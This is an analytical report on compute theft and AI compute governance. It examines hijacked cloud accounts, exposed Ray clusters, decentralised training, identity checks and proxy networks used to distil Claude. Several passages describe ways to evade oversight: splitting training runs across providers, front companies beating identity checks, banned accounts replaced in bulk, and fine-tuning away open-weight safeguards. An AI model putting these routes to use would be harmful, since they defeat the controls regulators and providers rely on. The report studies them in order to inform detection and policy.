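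The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. When the court papers became public in January 2025, members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some turned on each other. Microsoft's lawyers received emails from suspected members who blamed others in the network. Microsoft then filed an amended complaint naming four people, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

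Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* separates the people who made the tools from those who supplied them and those who used them to produce images. It places all four named defendants among the makers and suppliers, and identifies the users only by alias and the country where Microsoft believes they live. One of the emails claimed that a single service had over 3,500 users. The claim was an unverified tip from someone with a grudge, but if it is even roughly right, the lawsuit publicly identified very few of the people involved.

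Tracing the hijacked accounts led to Microsoft's customers, who were victims. Microsoft got much of its information about the network from the lawsuit and the quarrels it caused. This required a large company with its own investigators and lawyers, and abuse serious enough to justify the expense, so few victims of a $5,000 theft could do the same.

### Servers hijacked for mining

Cryptocurrency mining is the older use for stolen computing power. The thief runs a program that earns them digital coins by performing repetitive calculations, and the victim pays for the servers.

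AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes a campaign that began on November 2, 2025. The intruder had valid credentials with broad powers over several customers' accounts and did not need to exploit a flaw in Amazon's systems. Cryptocurrency mining started within ten minutes of entry. In some accounts the intruder created more than 50 clusters of small computing jobs. The intruder also set up 14 groups of servers, each with an initial target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999, and configured some of these groups to request machines with AI chips.

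The 14 groups could in theory have grown to almost 14,000 servers, but each account had a quota, which limits how many servers a customer can run without asking Amazon for more. The intruder checked the quotas before starting and later launched extra servers to use up what remained. A large AI company's account would be far more valuable to a thief than that of a new or small customer, whose quota would cap the theft at a modest size.

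Amazon found the campaign when its engineers noticed the same methods in several customers' accounts. It has not published the number of victims or hijacked chips. The mining software had more than 100,000 downloads, but one hijacked account could download it repeatedly, so this is not a count of victims. The intruder had also turned on a setting that prevents anyone from deleting a server until the setting is turned off, which could delay a victim's response or defeat an automatic one.

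In late November 2025, an intruder came closer to using stolen chips for AI training, according to a report Sysdig published the following February. The intruder found credentials in publicly readable storage and gained administrator powers in under ten minutes. After trying out nine hosted AI models, the intruder tried five times to start a powerful AI server, but Amazon had no spare capacity of that type. The intruder then started an older server with eight A100 chips, which cost $32.77 an hour, and shut it down after five minutes, having used less than $3 of computing power.

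A script the intruder left behind would have installed training software and begun training a model on the eight chips. It also tried to download code from an address that does not exist, which suggests an AI model had written the script and invented the address. Sysdig could not tell whether the intruder wanted to train a model or rent the server to someone else. The script would also have let the intruder reach the server without the stolen credentials, so changing the account's passwords might not have kept the intruder out.

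The victim was lucky that Amazon lacked capacity. The shortage of AI chips makes it hard for a thief to start many at short notice, but it does not protect a customer whose chips are already running.

### Clusters left open to the internet

Some thieves do not need an account. Ray is free software that spreads an AI job across many machines. Its developers designed it for private networks where everyone is trusted, but many users have connected it to the internet without a password. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), of the security company Oligo, found over 200,000 Ray servers exposed this way, up from a few thousand in their earlier research. Some of those servers are decoys, and Lumelsky and Elbaz do not say how many the attackers had entered.

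Researchers discovered the campaign in early November 2025 and think it may have begun in September 2024. The attackers used Ray's ordinary functions to send mining programs to every machine in a cluster. They took about 60 percent of the processing capacity, enough to earn well without making the owner's work fail completely. On some machines with A100 chips, Ray's monitoring page showed no chip activity while the mining program was using the chips. A cloud provider's own measurements of power or chip activity might have revealed the load, but the provider would have had little reason to find a busy AI cluster strange.

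One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent, according to Lumelsky and Elbaz, who also estimate that a single A100 costs $3 to $4 an hour. Most of the machines must have been ordinary servers, because $3 million a year divided among a thousand machines is only about 34 cents an hour each. The whole $3 million would rent only about a hundred A100s for a year.

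This kind of theft may not increase the victim's bill. A thief who starts new servers adds to the charges, but the owner of a Ray cluster is often already paying for the machines. The only sign may be that the owner's jobs run slowly. A more secure login for the cloud account would not have helped, because the attackers never logged in to it.

Oligo reported the attackers to GitLab, a code-sharing site they used to distribute their programs, and GitLab removed their account. They moved to a rival site, GitHub, within days. When GitHub removed them too, they opened a new account within two hours. Lumelsky and Elbaz know the group only by its usernames. Other criminals were breaking into the same clusters and deleting each other's mining programs, so a machine's owner, provider and current user could all be different parties, and the user could change from one day to the next.

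### What the published rates measure

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) attributes 27.2 percent of the break-ins in its data for the second half of 2025 to weak or missing credentials. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons* put the figure at 47.1 percent for the first half of the year. Google Cloud suggests that its stronger default settings helped. But the share of break-ins through flaws in customers' software rose to 44.5 percent over the same period, which alone could have lowered the share for credentials, even if thieves stole just as many credentials as before.

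The 2026 report also gives a much higher figure, 83 percent, for break-ins that exploited "identity issues". That figure comes from a different set of cases, the incidents that Mandiant handled at any major cloud or online software company. Some of these involved staff whom criminals had tricked by telephone, compromised suppliers or dishonest insiders. Stolen credentials in the ordinary sense made up 21 percent.

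Intruders targeted data in 73 percent of Mandiant's cases. They took over cloud resources for their own use in only 5 percent, and the examples involve sending scam messages and hosting fake login pages rather than using AI chips. The 5 percent figure probably understates the theft of computing power, because a company is unlikely to hire outside investigators over a few thousand dollars of cryptocurrency mining.

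All these percentages are shares of known break-ins. Google Cloud warns that its data cover only some of the activity it observed and may not represent all customers. Estimating how often accounts are hijacked would also require the number of accounts at risk and the number of unnoticed thefts, which the other sources do not provide. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* says that the market for illicit mining grew by 20 percent in 2025, but the number of victims cannot be worked out from a growth rate. Kaspersky, Sysdig, Pillar and Oligo all sell protection against the thefts they describe, and Amazon's article on the mining campaign also promotes Amazon's own detection service. Their individual cases are detailed enough to be credible, but their choice of cases and their worst-case losses probably make the problem look larger than a random sample would.

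Undetected cases have the opposite effect, particularly on estimates of how long thefts last. The intruder who started the eight-chip server lost access after 111 minutes. On one Ray cluster, the attackers kept a connection open for 22 hours, and their campaign may have lasted fourteen months. A thief running up $100,000 a day would need ten days to cost a victim $1 million. Some intruders who wanted data stayed much longer. Google Cloud describes one espionage group that kept its access for over two years and another that remained hidden for at least 18 months. But copying files is much easier to hide than running thousands of chips, so those cases do not show that anyone could steal a large amount of computing power for as long.

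No public case appears to show anyone training a large model on stolen computing power. The closest example is the training script on the eight-chip server. Providers do not normally read their customers' programs, so some training may have passed for ordinary use or mining. Still, most thieves have little reason to try. Mining earns money within minutes on almost any machine and loses little when the victim shuts it down. Training a large model requires many closely connected chips for weeks, and an interruption could leave the thief with nothing worth selling. Lumelsky and Elbaz also found that attackers on the hijacked Ray clusters could reach companies' private models, source code and data. Such a thief could copy a finished model far more quickly than train a new one.

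## Could stolen or split-up computing power reach the size of a frontier training run?

Thieves have run up bills of more than $100,000 in a day on other people's accounts. If they could spend that much a day on raw chips, they could pay for a small training run in two days. A run the size of those used for frontier models, the most capable of their time, would take them years. A developer with money can avoid notice more easily by dividing a run among several accounts and paying for all of them.

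### What $100,000 a day would buy

Suppose a thief spends $100,000 of a victim's money each day on H100s at $2.50 an hour. The price is an assumption, since rates vary widely between providers and contracts. The money buys 40,000 chip-hours a day, enough to keep about 1,670 chips running around the clock. At 40 percent utilisation, a day's theft yields:

40,000 chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP

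| Size of run | H100-hours | Bill at $2.50 an hour | Time at $100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | $170,000 | Under 2 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 700,000 | $1.7 million | 17 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | $17 million | About 6 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | $170 million | Nearly 5 years |

The bill is a better measure than the time taken, because it doesn't depend on how fast the thief uses the computing power. The largest losses in Google's cases were about $1 million for one organisation, which would buy roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 17 thefts of that size, and a run of 10^26 about 170. This comparison favours the thief by assuming that the whole sum could be spent on direct use of chips. Those bills, like Sysdig's estimate, were for answers from hosted models, and nobody has shown that a thief could get direct use of chips worth as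 much.

The result changes moderately with the price and type of chip. The eight-A100 server that an intruder briefly started in November 2025 cost $4.10 per chip-hour, and an A100 has less than a third of an H100's speed. With A100s at that price, $100,000 a day buys about 10^22 FLOP, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes two and a half years. Halving utilisation to 20 percent doubles all the training times in the table. More victims would make a larger difference. Under the table's original assumptions, ten accounts losing $100,000 a day each would supply 10^25 FLOP in 17 days and 10^26 in six months, provided the thief could make the chips in all ten work together.

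The answer depends most on how long the theft lasts. Price and utilisation change it by a factor of two to five, but known thefts of computing power have lasted from under two hours to possibly fourteen months. In the 111 minutes that the intruder with the eight A100s had, even 1,670 H100s would deliver less than a two-thousandth of a training run of 10^25 operations. Fourteen months, the possible length of the Ray campaign, would be long enough for the same H100s to complete that run, but the Ray attackers often added no new charges that might have exposed them.

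### Obstacles to training on stolen chips

The account's quota would probably stop the thief first. To get 1,670 H100s, the thief would have to start about 210 servers with eight chips each, which few customers' quotas would allow. The provider would also need that many chips available, and the intruder with the eight A100s had failed to get even one server of a more powerful type.

The bill would also attract attention. If the theft cost $100,000 a day, a customer that normally spends $20,000 a month would exceed its usual monthly spending in under five hours. A spending alert would catch this if someone read it. The theft would be hardest to notice at a large AI company, where the usual bill might hide it and the quota might allow it, but such a company also has the most reason to monitor how its chips are used.

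Ordinary training needs very fast connections as well. Each chip processes a batch of data, works out small adjustments to the model and shares them with the other chips before going on. This happens several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the news site Transformer. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) puts the speed of links between servers in a data center at tens of gigabytes per second. Internet connections usually carry hundreds of megabits per second, roughly a thousand times less. Chips in ten hijacked accounts at ten different sites therefore could not train one model in the usual way.

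Machines also fail. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Developers cope by saving the model often and restarting from the last copy. A thief could do this too, but if the victim closes the account, the thief loses all the chips at once and has to find another account just as large.

### Training over slow connections

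Newer training methods reduce the need for fast links between machines and make it easier to continue a run when machines are lost, but they don't address quotas, shortages or bills.

The best known is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model on different data for a fixed number of steps without contacting the others. The sites then compare how far their copies have moved from the common starting point. If θ stands for the shared parameters and θ_m for the copy at site m, the average change across M sites is:

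Δ = (1/M) × the sum of (θ − θ_m) over all sites

An optimiser, the program that adjusts the parameters, uses Δ to update the shared model, and every site resumes training from the updated version. Communicating once every 500 steps instead of after every step, for example, cuts the traffic by a factor of 500.

Training a large model over home connections is practical only if the computers exchange updates less often or send smaller ones. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary methods would take 5,000 years to train a 671-billion-parameter model this way, because each of 235,000 updates would take eight days to send. DiLoCo's developers found that exchanging updates every 500 steps caused only a small loss of quality, and other researchers have since compressed the updates.

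The method becomes less efficient as sites are added, because their copies of the model drift apart and averaging them wastes some of the work. Splitting a training run across eight sites instead of one has about the same effect on the model as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Epoch AI estimates that if each further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, 10,000 sites would need six times as many FLOP as a single data center to train an equally good model.

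*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a paper from Google, describes a way to keep training a model when chips fail. Each group of chips trains at its own pace, and a central program merges updates from the working groups without waiting for the rest. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, conventional training did useful work only 40 percent of the time, even when it could continue on fewer chips. Dividing the chips into 16 independent groups raised this to 86 percent. The failures were simulated and the real experiments used only thousands of chips, but the models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. If a thief used this method across several hijacked accounts, losing one might therefore slow the run without ending it.

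### The largest runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods. In "distributed" training, one organisation coordinates several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In "decentralised" training, many parties contribute chips without a central coordinator, though no project has yet fully achieved this. A regulator can easily identify who is responsible for a distributed run, but a decentralised one might have hundreds of contributors and nobody in charge.

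The table gives two decentralised runs from 2026 and an earlier one for comparison. The FLOP figures follow from the six-FLOP rule.

| Run | Parameters | Training FLOP | Sites | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 | Computing 82 percent of the time |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 at once, from at least 70 participants | Computing 94.5 percent of the time |
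| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 contributing machines | 63 percent of a central H100 system's |

The efficiency figures measure different things. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 minutes of computing in each round with 70 seconds of communication. This comparison leaves out any learning lost when sites average their copies. The Pluralis figure compares how much text the system processed per unit of computing power. That run lasted 40 days and used mostly consumer graphics cards, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

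Covenant-72B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained conventionally three years earlier. It scored 67 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against 66 percent for Llama 2, but did worse on some other tests. Large decentralised runs do not always succeed. A version of Consilience 40B, a 2025 project that used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, scored 24 percent on MMLU, no better than guessing.

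Training Covenant-72B took about as much computing as $830,000 of H100 time would buy, which is close to the largest thefts in Google's cases. The run would have to be 20 times larger to reach 10^25 FLOP and 200 times larger to reach 10^26. Its organisers let anyone with suitable hardware join without vetting them, so they could not have said who was behind each group of chips.

Decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, by Epoch AI's count. Other decentralised networks suggest how large these runs could become. Folding@home, whose volunteers lent their computers for protein research, reached a speed that would deliver 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same investment in AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI still thinks decentralised projects are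 unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade, because they would struggle to gather enough chips. Recent growth supports this view, since the largest decentralised runs grew only about fivefold a year from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B.

A rich developer could buy the chips instead. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that a training run on dispersed hardware could pass 10^24 FLOP for $1.6 million, 10^25 for $31 million and 10^26 for $3.8 billion. The cost rises steeply because efficiency falls, and the largest run would produce a model only about as good as one trained efficiently at a single site with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. These estimates extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 sites, so the largest is the least certain. Rahman considers internet monitoring too easy to evade and prefers chip registers, whistleblower programs, and ordinary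 police and intelligence work. Registers would have to count a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

### Splitting a run among paid accounts

A developer that pays its own bills can rent chips for months because there is no victim to report it. In the earlier example, the developer moved a run of 10^26 FLOP through five providers in turn, renting 32,000 chips from each for eighteen days. With low-communication methods, it could instead use all five at once, renting 6,400 chips from each for ninety days. Each provider would still record 2 × 10^25 FLOP but would see only a fifth as many chips in use. A rule based on the rate of use would therefore be less likely to catch this.

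Providers that do not compare records could easily miss a run split among them, since none of them would know the total computing power used. Traffic between the sites might reveal the split, but INTELLECT-1's sites contacted each other only about once every 38 minutes. The largest companies also divide runs as a normal part of their business. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how a company could spread one enormous run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart to find enough electricity. Kryś and colleagues think the new methods make parallel splitting much more feasible, though they are unsure whether anyone will try it.

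*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that providers could detect both schemes if they reported large jobs to each other or to a central body. A provider would first mark a job as possible training if its total FLOP, its speed or the traffic among its servers passed a set level. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the paper suggests marking jobs at 10^24, so that even a hundredth of a run would count. The central body would then add up each customer's marked jobs, whether they ran one after another or ran together and exchanged data. It would inspect any customer whose total or speed was high enough for a frontier run.

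A customer can add fake activity to disguise a job but cannot remove the computing that training needs. Seferis and Fist's method therefore has a sound basis, as long as each provider can recognise training on its own chips, which *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) treats as essential. Seferis and Fist concede that the method would fail if the parts of a run could train with almost no communication.

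They also assume that providers know their customers, so front companies are a problem here too. If five parts of a run took place at the same time under five different names, the data moving between them might reveal the connection. Running the parts in sequence would be much harder to notice, because the partly trained model has to move only once from each provider to the next.

The main argument against worrying too much about splitting is that large clusters are few and easy to notice. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can run frontier training, and Heim and colleagues think a developer would need to use more than ten to stay under a well-chosen threshold. At $2.50 an hour, the five-provider scheme would cost about $35 million at each company, and few unknown customers spend that much.

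The argument is convincing for runs well above 10^26 FLOP but weaker for smaller ones. A 10^25 FLOP run lasting ninety days needs about 3,200 H100s, or 640 at each of five providers. Epoch AI estimates that the world had computing power equal to 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the whole run would use about 0.02 percent of it.

A large training run now takes up little space. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that Marin, an open project that began at Stanford University, started training a model in August 2026 and expected to finish in about three months. The model has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them for each token. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网, in *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), puts the run at 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP on 11 of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 systems, each a cabinet with 72 chips. At the same rate, about 40 such cabinets would reach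 10^25 FLOP in the same time. Marin publishes its progress as it trains, but a data center could house 40 cabinets for an undisclosed run without looking unusual.

### What fits below the thresholds

A thief rarely needs to train a frontier model to do harm. Many developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and modifying or running one takes far less computing power than training it.

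Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on selected examples, is especially cheap. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B on 14.8 billion tokens to make it follow instructions. This took about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a little over one percent of the original training, and would cost about $11,000 in H100 time. The thief in the hospital example, who used 12,000 chip-hours in a weekend, could have done it twice. Seferis and Fist warn that fine-tuning can also cheaply remove an open-weight model's safeguards. They did not think the models of the time were dangerous enough for this to be a serious problem, but expected that future ones might be.

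Running a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. With a model like Marin's, the hospital thief could have produced about 90 billion tokens over the weekend, even at 10 percent utilisation. That is as much text as half a million novels, and it could support many scams or automated hacking attempts. Rules based on training FLOP do not count the computing power used to generate this text.

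Specialised models can also be small. Order 14110 set a much lower reporting threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The hypothetical theft of $100,000 of computing power a day would reach that threshold in under two days, and the run would cost less than a fifth of the largest losses in Google's cases.

The amount of computing needed for a given ability is also falling, by about threefold a year according to an estimate cited by Seferis and Fist. Chips provide about 1.37 times as much computing per dollar each year, according to Rahman, so the cost of a given ability falls roughly fourfold a year. Individual teams can at least match the threefold estimate. Hall reports that within a year Marin's developers found a recipe that trained models 3.6 times faster than their earlier one in practice, and 6.7 times faster in theory.

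GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the threefold trend has held, an equally capable model would now take about 3 × 10^23, or $600,000 of H100 time. But Covenant-72B used more than that and only matched Llama 2, a much weaker model than GPT-4. The trend describes what developers with the best methods and data can achieve, and a thief would need those methods and data as well as the chips. Downloading a good model would usually make more sense. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of the European threshold.

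### Which rules theft threatens

Theft is a marginal problem for the 10^26 thresholds in California and New York. To train a model that large, thieves would have to steal about $170 million of chip time, far more than in any theft on record, and keep the chips running as one system. Paying for computing power and splitting it up is the more realistic way around these rules. Theft is also unlikely to reach the European threshold of 10^25, though a group that kept control of a large AI company's chips for months could do so.

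Lower thresholds are much more vulnerable to theft of computing power. Some researchers have proposed an international ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, with monitoring from 10^22. A thief could pass the upper threshold with $1.7 million of chip time, and the lower one in less than a day by stealing chip time at a rate of $100,000 a day. Any new rule that revived the 10^23 threshold for biological models would be similarly vulnerable.

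A thief can, however, exceed a limit on computing speed without having to stay hidden for long. The limit of 12 million TPP in the US remote-access rule of November 2026 equals about 760 H100s, fewer than half the number in the hypothetical theft.

Theft most weakens rules that bar particular people from any access, since even a use as small as the Russian student's gets around them. It weakens identity checks on small accounts just as much, because a thief who takes over a verified account does not have to pass the check.

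## How well do identity checks keep out false customers?

Someone who opens an account under a false name has to get past the provider's identity check, unlike someone who steals an existing account. These checks stop careless applicants and leave records for investigators, but they are much weaker against people with genuine papers and organisations that can afford to open thousands of accounts.

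### What a check consists of

A provider usually combines several kinds of evidence, and none of them fully settles who the customer is.

| Part of the check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document, often with a live photograph | The document looks genuine and the applicant resembles the picture | Whether the applicant is acting for someone else |
| Company register | A company of that name exists and has listed directors | Whether those directors run it |
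| Payment details | A bank or card issuer accepted someone as a customer | Whether the payer is the user, or stole the card |
| Beneficial owners | Who owns or controls the company, by its own account | Owners who hide behind other people |
| Sanctions and export lists | The names the customer gave are not listed | Names the customer did not give |
| Later monitoring | How the account behaves, and which other accounts resemble it | The name of the person using it |

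Company registers vary in quality. For most of its history the British register recorded whatever applicants submitted, and it began requiring directors and owners to prove their identities only in November 2025. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from reporting their beneficial owners to the federal government, so a provider checking a Delaware company depends largely on what the company tells it. This also weakens the sanctions check. The Treasury treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned people own at least half of it, even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list, so a provider has to know who the owners are before it can check them against the lists.

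A false customer may apply as an invented person or under a stolen identity. An invented person has no history, so a provider that checks the application against official records may find no match. A stolen identity does match the records, because the person exists, so the provider needs proof that the applicant is that person. Comparing a live video of the applicant with the passport photograph might provide that proof. The person whose identity was stolen may also eventually complain.

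Someone paid to lend their name can also pass the video check, because their face matches their passport. The provider may notice later that someone in another country is using the account. A genuine company set up as a front is even harder to catch because it has real directors and a real bank account, and it pays its bills. Better document scanning helps against invented people and some stolen identities, but not against paid stand-ins or front companies, because their documents are real.

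### How one customer obtained $3.5 million of computing

Between January and August 2021, Charles O. Parks III tricked two cloud companies out of more than $3.5 million of computing, which he used to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. He opened accounts under various names and email addresses, including some belonging to two companies he ran, MultiMillionaire LLC and CP3O LLC, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. Prosecutors did not name the providers, but DCD's *Nebraska man indicted for defrauding two cloud providers in cryptojacking scheme* notes that the prosecutors' descriptions fit Amazon and Microsoft. If those are the companies, Amazon lost $2.5 million and Microsoft lost over $969,000.

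The providers did question Parks about his unusual use and unpaid bills. He told one of them that he was building "a global online training company" to serve 10,000 students at once, but the company did not exist. The providers still gave him higher levels of service and let him put off paying, prosecutors alleged in *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024).

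Parks had five accounts at one provider. Twice, he began using a new account within a day of the provider suspending the previous one for nonpayment and fraud, as Reddick reports in *Nebraska man allegedly defrauded cloud providers of millions via cryptojacking*. The provider had recognised the fraud but apparently did not connect the new account with the suspended one. It also seems to have accepted his stated purpose without much evidence, though a business with 10,000 simultaneous students ought to have had a website, teachers and income.

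Much of this was a failure of credit control. If the providers had demanded payment in advance, Parks could not have run up such a debt under any name. Requiring prepayment would not help a regulator much, though, because a front company can pay in advance. The US proposal of 2024 would not have helped much either. Parks was an American, so a provider would have had to collect his details but not verify them.

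At the H100 price assumed earlier, $3.5 million would buy about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the European threshold. That sum is also more than three times the largest loss in Google's cases of stolen access. Parks took about $14,000 a day on average, far less than the hypothetical thief, but he kept going for eight months by telling a plausible story.

The accounts eventually led investigators to him, and it may have helped that one of his companies bore his online nickname. But the arrest came in April 2024, more than two and a half years after the fraud ended. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz.

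### How hard is it to get a front company?

Parks was careless about hiding his links to his companies. A more careful fraudster would want a shell company that nobody could trace to its owner. Shell companies exist legally but do little or no business, and international standards require the firms that sell them to identify their customers. In 2011 and 2012, three political scientists tested whether the firms did so.

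For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for help setting up a company. Sharman explains in a 2014 post on the Global Anticorruption Blog, also titled *Global Shell Games*, that they posed as 21 invented customers, some of whom should have looked suspicious. They varied the emails at random. Some mentioned international law or the penalties for breaking it, some offered extra money, and others contained only the basic request. They recorded which identity documents each firm demanded.

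Of the replies, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent did not ask for any identity document. Firms in the rich countries of the OECD were significantly less compliant than firms in developing countries or tax havens (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017, *Anonymous shell companies*). This is a problem for any cloud provider that treats companies from rich countries as low risk.

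Suspicious details did not reliably make the firms more careful. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) reports that fewer firms answered customers who seemed to pose a corruption risk, but those that did answer were less likely to follow the rules. Offering to pay a premium also reduced compliance. Mentioning international law had no significant effect in that analysis, although Allred and colleagues found that firms in tax havens did respond to it.

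These figures measure what firms asked for by email. Some firms that asked for nothing might have wanted a passport before completing the sale, and some that never replied may have been suspicious. But asking for a passport is only the first step in a check, and the experiment did not test whether firms would have spotted a forged one. The results are also more than a decade old. Still, they are a reason not to treat an entry in a company register as proof that somebody has identified the owner.

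Rules have improved more than practice since then. In 2022 the Financial Action Task Force found that 52 percent of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, but only 9 percent were applying them effectively.

A front company also needs a bank account, which gives a bank the chance to notice what the seller of the company missed. Some banks fail to do so despite the threat of heavy penalties. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024, the US Justice Department said that the bank had left 92 percent of its transaction volume unmonitored for over six years. Three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and one of them gave bank employees gift cards to help it do so. A cloud provider that accepts a business bank account as evidence of identity relies on checks like these. It has less reason than a bank to be strict,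 because in most places no law yet punishes it for accepting a false customer who pays.

### Fraudulent accounts at AI companies

AI companies have published the most detailed recent evidence of large-scale use of false customers, though it concerns access to finished models rather than rented chips. These customers usually want to distill a model, which means training their own model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid others from doing it with Claude, and the company does not sell access to Claude in China.

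In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers got access through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and relay customers' requests through them. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

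In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, gave much larger figures.

| Developer | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
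|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million, May to July | Over 3,500 at the peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million, May to July | 5,380 during one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | No figure |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | 273 during one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Over 1,500 |

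The two Alibaba totals cover overlapping periods. The difference probably reflects both heavier use after the letter and older traffic that Anthropic later traced to Alibaba. Anthropic also named SenseTime, which it says bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude. It again named MiniMax, which had allegedly set up its own proxy service through a shell company that did not disclose the connection.

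The number of exchanges per account matters as much as the total. At its peak, Alibaba's traffic averaged about 860 exchanges per account per day, which is a lot for one person but not for a business running software. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests through its 5,380 accounts in ten days. That is fewer than six a day per account, so the volume of a typical account would not have looked odd.

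Anthropic therefore had to compare accounts with one another. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Anthropic says it then used technical details of the requests to trace them to particular DeepSeek researchers, and that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff there. If this is right, monitoring revealed the organisations behind thousands of accounts whose stated identities were false. But the pattern became visible only after the accounts had sent a large amount of traffic, and by then the developers had many of the answers they wanted.

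Anthropic has an interest in these claims because it competes with the firms it accuses and supports the export controls that it says distillation undermines. It has described its evidence but has not published enough for outsiders to check the attributions. MeriTalk reports that the FBI and two other US agencies made similar accusations in a joint advisory on September 8, 2026, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu (under its international name, Z.AI) and StepFun. The advisory is only partly independent support, since Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities.

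The Chinese government rejects the accusations. The commerce ministry's statement about Moonshot, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries, according to a summary by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. After the September advisory, the foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance but did not answer the allegations about particular firms. The Next Web, in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, knew of no rebuttal from the firms.

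*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a Chinese expert who called the case against Alibaba an attempt to hold back Chinese technology. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

The methods would not transfer easily to training on rented chips. A developer can spread millions of questions to Claude over thousands of accounts without losing anything, because each question is independent. Training a model requires chips that work together, and each new account would have a small quota. A network of 5,000 false accounts could be very useful for running or fine-tuning open-weight models, but it would not amount to a 5,000-chip training cluster.

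### What stricter verification has changed

AI companies used to ask most customers for little more than an email address and a payment method. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government identity document before using some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. One document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. If a network like Moonshot's had to register each account as a separate organisation, it would need 5,380 different people's documents every three months.

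Anthropic has mainly checked accounts that already look suspicious. It can demand proof of identity when it detects signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that do not provide it. In February 2026 it also tightened checks on educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, because fraudsters were exploiting the easier terms for these groups. Checking accounts when they look suspicious spares ordinary customers the trouble, but an account sending six requests a day may never look suspicious.

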